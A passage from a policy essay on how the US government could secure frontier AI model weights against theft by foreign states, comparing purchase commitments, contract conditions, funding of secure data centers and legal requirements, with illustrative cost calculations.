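An agency that wants a secured service first needs someone to build the center. Many potential customers were interested in Digital's VAX security kernel, but the company wasn't convinced they would buy enough of it. An advance purchase commitment is meant to solve this problem. Before anyone builds, the government promises to buy a stated amount of service from a supplier that meets the standard. The supplier can borrow against the promise, and the government pays nothing if no supplier meets the standard.

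In an invented case, the center costs $10 billion and the supplier has to recover the money over five years. It needs $2 billion a year before operating costs and interest. If it borrows at 8%, the yearly payment is:

$10 billion × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ≈ $2.5 billion

Chips become outdated quickly, so the supplier might want to recover the money in three years. The payment would then be about $3.9 billion a year. Even the basic $2 billion is a lot compared with what the government spends on AI:

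| Government spending | Amount | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon agreement with a frontier developer, if it reached its ceiling in a year | $200 million | 10% |
| All four agreements, on the same assumption | $800 million | 40% |
| Average yearly orders under JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract | A little over $1 billion | About 50% |
| AI-related federal contracts of all kinds, August 2023 | $4.6 billion | 230% |

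The $4.6 billion figure comes from Nevo's essay. It is three years old and predates the Pentagon's agreements with the frontier developers, so it is a poor guide to what agencies now pay for frontier models. Actual spending may be well below the ceilings. A policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million.

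However, $2 billion a year overstates the price of the security, because the agency would also get the computing capacity. If an ordinary center with the same capacity cost $7 billion, security would account for $3 billion, or $600 million a year before interest. An agency that already planned to buy that much computing would need only the extra $600 million a year. The $46 billion the administration has requested for government-owned AI infrastructure would pay for four such centers.

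Suppliers would have to believe the promise. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and agencies in the 1980s often waived security requirements when a cheaper product was available, so a supplier would probably want a large payment if the government canceled. The government would want to test the center before paying, because otherwise a commitment to buy something labeled SL5 would reward the supplier with the most convincing documents.

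A developer has good reasons to accept such a deal, because it gets a large customer and doesn't have to change anything for its other customers. But as in the earlier calculation with several copies, even a perfectly secure government center would leave the commercial copy as easy to steal as before.

The purchase would give more protection to a model that existed nowhere else. A developer might finish training a model, discover that it was too dangerous to sell, and move it into the government's center. The developer would have to delete every other copy, and the model would still have been exposed to theft during training.

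### Making company-wide security a condition of contracts

The government could buy only from developers that protect every copy of their model weights, including copies that serve other customers and copies used for research. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 might impose this condition, depending on how the Pentagon writes the rules.

The most prominent recent proposal to use contracts in this way was aimed at dangerous model capabilities rather than theft. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the administration to review new frontier models before release and deny government contracts to companies that failed, according to CNA. The review would assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons development. It would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to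 train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CNA does not mention any condition on protecting the weights. A developer could apparently pass by building good safeguards into its model, yet store the weights where a foreign state could steal them and remove the safeguards.

ARI's basic idea would work for weight theft if the review also covered the company's security. A later paper, ARI (2026), is more relevant to theft. It recommends designating the AI sector as critical infrastructure, sharing more information about threats, and spending more on security research. But these measures would mostly help developers protect themselves, and none is a condition of purchase.

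A contract could begin with a standard that companies can meet soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, and a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. RAND adapted them from the same federal catalog of security controls that Thiergart and colleagues used, so an agency could require SL3 now and set dates for moving to SL4 and SL5. The dates would have to be binding, because after "C2 by '92" most manufacturers stopped at the class the government enforced.

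Other documents seem less suitable as standards for now. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the government's standards institute, looks for gaps in data center security but offers only basic recommendations. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of existing standards, considers attacks by states and skilled insiders. Such studies can help the government write requirements, but an inspector can't use them to decide whether a company has passed.

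The inspections could follow defense practice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the Pentagon stations staff in contractors' factories to watch the work as it happens, and it recommends something similar for AI. Developers have also agreed, under a White House accord from September, to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Townhall suggests using these evaluators to check that companies keep other promises. The evaluators could also check weight security if they had enough access and included people who knew how foreign intelligence services operate. Their reports would need careful protection, because a list of a laboratory's weaknesses would be useful to a thief.

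Cost is the most obvious reason for a developer to refuse. In the hypothetical example of a $2 billion security program, the developer was $1.55 billion a year short. If it raised no prices and made a 30% profit on government sales, agencies would have to spend about $5.2 billion a year with that one company to cover the shortfall. That is more than six times the combined ceiling of the four Pentagon agreements. Accepting the condition is easier to justify if every leading developer does the same, because they can then all raise their prices a little without losing customers to each other.

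Developers want more from the government than sales. Townhall reports that several of them have committed $2.4 billion of computing power, three times that combined ceiling, to the Genesis Mission, a federal science program. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* quotes companies that asked the president to confront industrial espionage and make it easier to work with national security departments. A developer might accept inspections in return for intelligence about the spies targeting it.

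But a developer may also fear giving the government more power over it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, noted that the government's action in June kept two leading models offline for 18 days. The Pentagon had already used a supply-chain label against Anthropic in an unrelated dispute. A company with that experience might worry that security inspectors would fail it whenever it disagreed with an official.

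In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks that the national security risks of frontier AI are real and that governments will inevitably take more control, but he fears that this could give intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees control of the technology. A condition on government purchases could avoid some of that risk if the government published the standard in advance, let an independent body do the inspections, and imposed no penalty beyond the loss of contracts. A secret standard that the government both wrote and enforced would be much easier to abuse.

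### Funding research and facilities

In his essay for IFP, Nevo proposes the most complete spending program, a national effort over two to three years, led by the White House, that would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and intelligence support. The program would deal directly with weight theft, as well as sabotage and tampering.

For the buildings, he starts with a study of whether an SL5 data center is feasible. The Defense or Energy Department would then fund small pilot facilities to run finished models, not train new ones. Government agencies could use these facilities for sensitive work while engineers tested the security. The facilities could also house a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed much better protection.

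If the pilots succeeded, the government would build full-scale facilities with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and partnerships with companies would run them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems to find weaknesses, using methods that commercial testers can't legally or practically copy. These attacks would test security far better than a SOC 2 audit or a company's own certificate.

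The protection would depend on what developers put in the facilities. If they trained and served their commercial models there, the government's money would protect the original weights. If they only sent a copy for government use, taxpayers would have spent tens of billions and left the original unsecured. A developer might refuse to move its research into a government-owned building, particularly after the events of June. It would also have to persuade its engineers to work there.

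Some of the research would be useful to developers wherever they kept their weights. Nevo wants the government to share its technology for making hardware resistant to tampering, some of which it has kept to itself. Gekker and colleagues recommend work on special hardware that would itself protect the weights, so that even national security sites could rely on it. Better chips could protect the commercial and research copies as well as the copy in a foreign data center. Developers have little reason to refuse such help, though they might not pay for installing the results.

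Nevo answers the objection that security would slow AI development by proposing that the government develop the tools for SL5 now, and that developers or agencies use them only when a model becomes important enough. Building the tools doesn't in itself slow anyone down, but deciding when to use them is difficult. If switching on SL5 takes six months, as the task force hopes, and a leading model stays ahead for only a few months, a thief could take the model before the new protection was working. The decision would have to come well before the dangerous model existed, when the delay would seem hardest to justify.

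Waiting may also make it impossible to secure data centers later. TIME's *Exclusive Report* described research by Gladstone AI in 2025. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the research, warned that the US could end up with dozens of data centers that nobody could upgrade to the necessary level of security. TIME reported that officials and data center operators told the researchers about a theft of intellectual property from a leading American technology company's AI data center, but did not specify whether the thieves took weights. Gladstone advises the US government on AI security and so benefits from interest in the subject, but Harris's warning agrees with the SL5 Task Force's reason for starting with buildings and chips.

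Others propose different starting points. FAI's *Developing an AI Action Plan* recommends that the president use emergency powers to speed up construction of secure AI data centers for the Defense Department. This would reduce the delay, but centers for the department's own use wouldn't protect commercial copies of the models. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot to find out how much advanced security costs and whether it works. It also recommends that the NSA offer developers and data centers voluntary help detecting threats.

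The pilot seems a sensible first purchase even for someone who doubts that SL5 is worthwhile, because every estimate of SL5's price so far, including those in the invented examples, is a guess. A pilot costing a few hundred million dollars could show whether a full-scale center would cost 10% more than an ordinary one or three times as much.

### Requiring security by law

There are two main reasons to think a law would work better than government purchasing. A law can cover copies of model weights that no purchase would, including those of an unreleased model at a company that sells nothing to the government. It also applies to competitors at the same time, so a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one.

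In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. They focus on the laboratories' own security, so their article bears on weight theft much more directly than ARI's review of what models can do. They address the president, who can direct agencies and change how they buy but can't create a new legal duty for every developer without Congress.

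A security law can leave the level of protection up to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. But the law doesn't set a security level or name an attacker that the developer must be able to stop. A developer that promised protection only against criminals, and delivered it, could comply and still be an easy target for a nation-state.

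California's reporting rule is also narrow. A developer has to report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it for research. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require Pentagon suppliers to report the theft itself.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further. It proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. The hazards it names are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Weight theft could lead to the first two, so protecting the weights would fit among the safeguards, but the agencies would have to add that requirement and make it specific.

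A strict law might favor the largest companies. A $2 billion security program would cost Anthropic about 3% of its annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue, but it would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue four times that revenue. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals and could benefit commercially from the rules they support. A law that required secrecy for every frontier model would also stop American companies from publishing their frontier models' weights, while Chinese companies could continue to publish theirs.

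Exempting small companies would not fully solve this, because a state could also steal a dangerous model from a small company. It would be better to base the duty on what a model can do, and to let smaller developers rent space in a secure center partly funded by the government. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose two useful tests for any such rule. It should not disadvantage more cautious laboratories, and it should not create a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power.

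Politics may be a bigger obstacle than design. In May, Trump canceled the signing of an earlier version of his June order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks argued that its 90-day review period would slow American laboratories in their competition with China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The version he signed made the review shorter and voluntary. A requirement to move research onto an isolated network would delay developers far more. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no indication that the government would compel companies to act.

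The administration may be creating something like a license without a law. Conner calls the administration's unpublished framework on access to new models "de facto" licensing. Officials could quickly add a security requirement to such a system, and developers might comply to avoid another shutdown. But a secure data center takes years to build, and no company can design one around a rule that officials can change without notice.

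Congress can't sensibly require developers to meet SL5 next year, since nobody has built a facility that meets it. A law could require SL3 soon and set a later date for SL5, with the SL5 requirement taking effect only after a pilot center had withstood test attacks by the government. In the meantime, it could require developers to design new data centers that can be upgraded and to tell chip makers which security features they will need.
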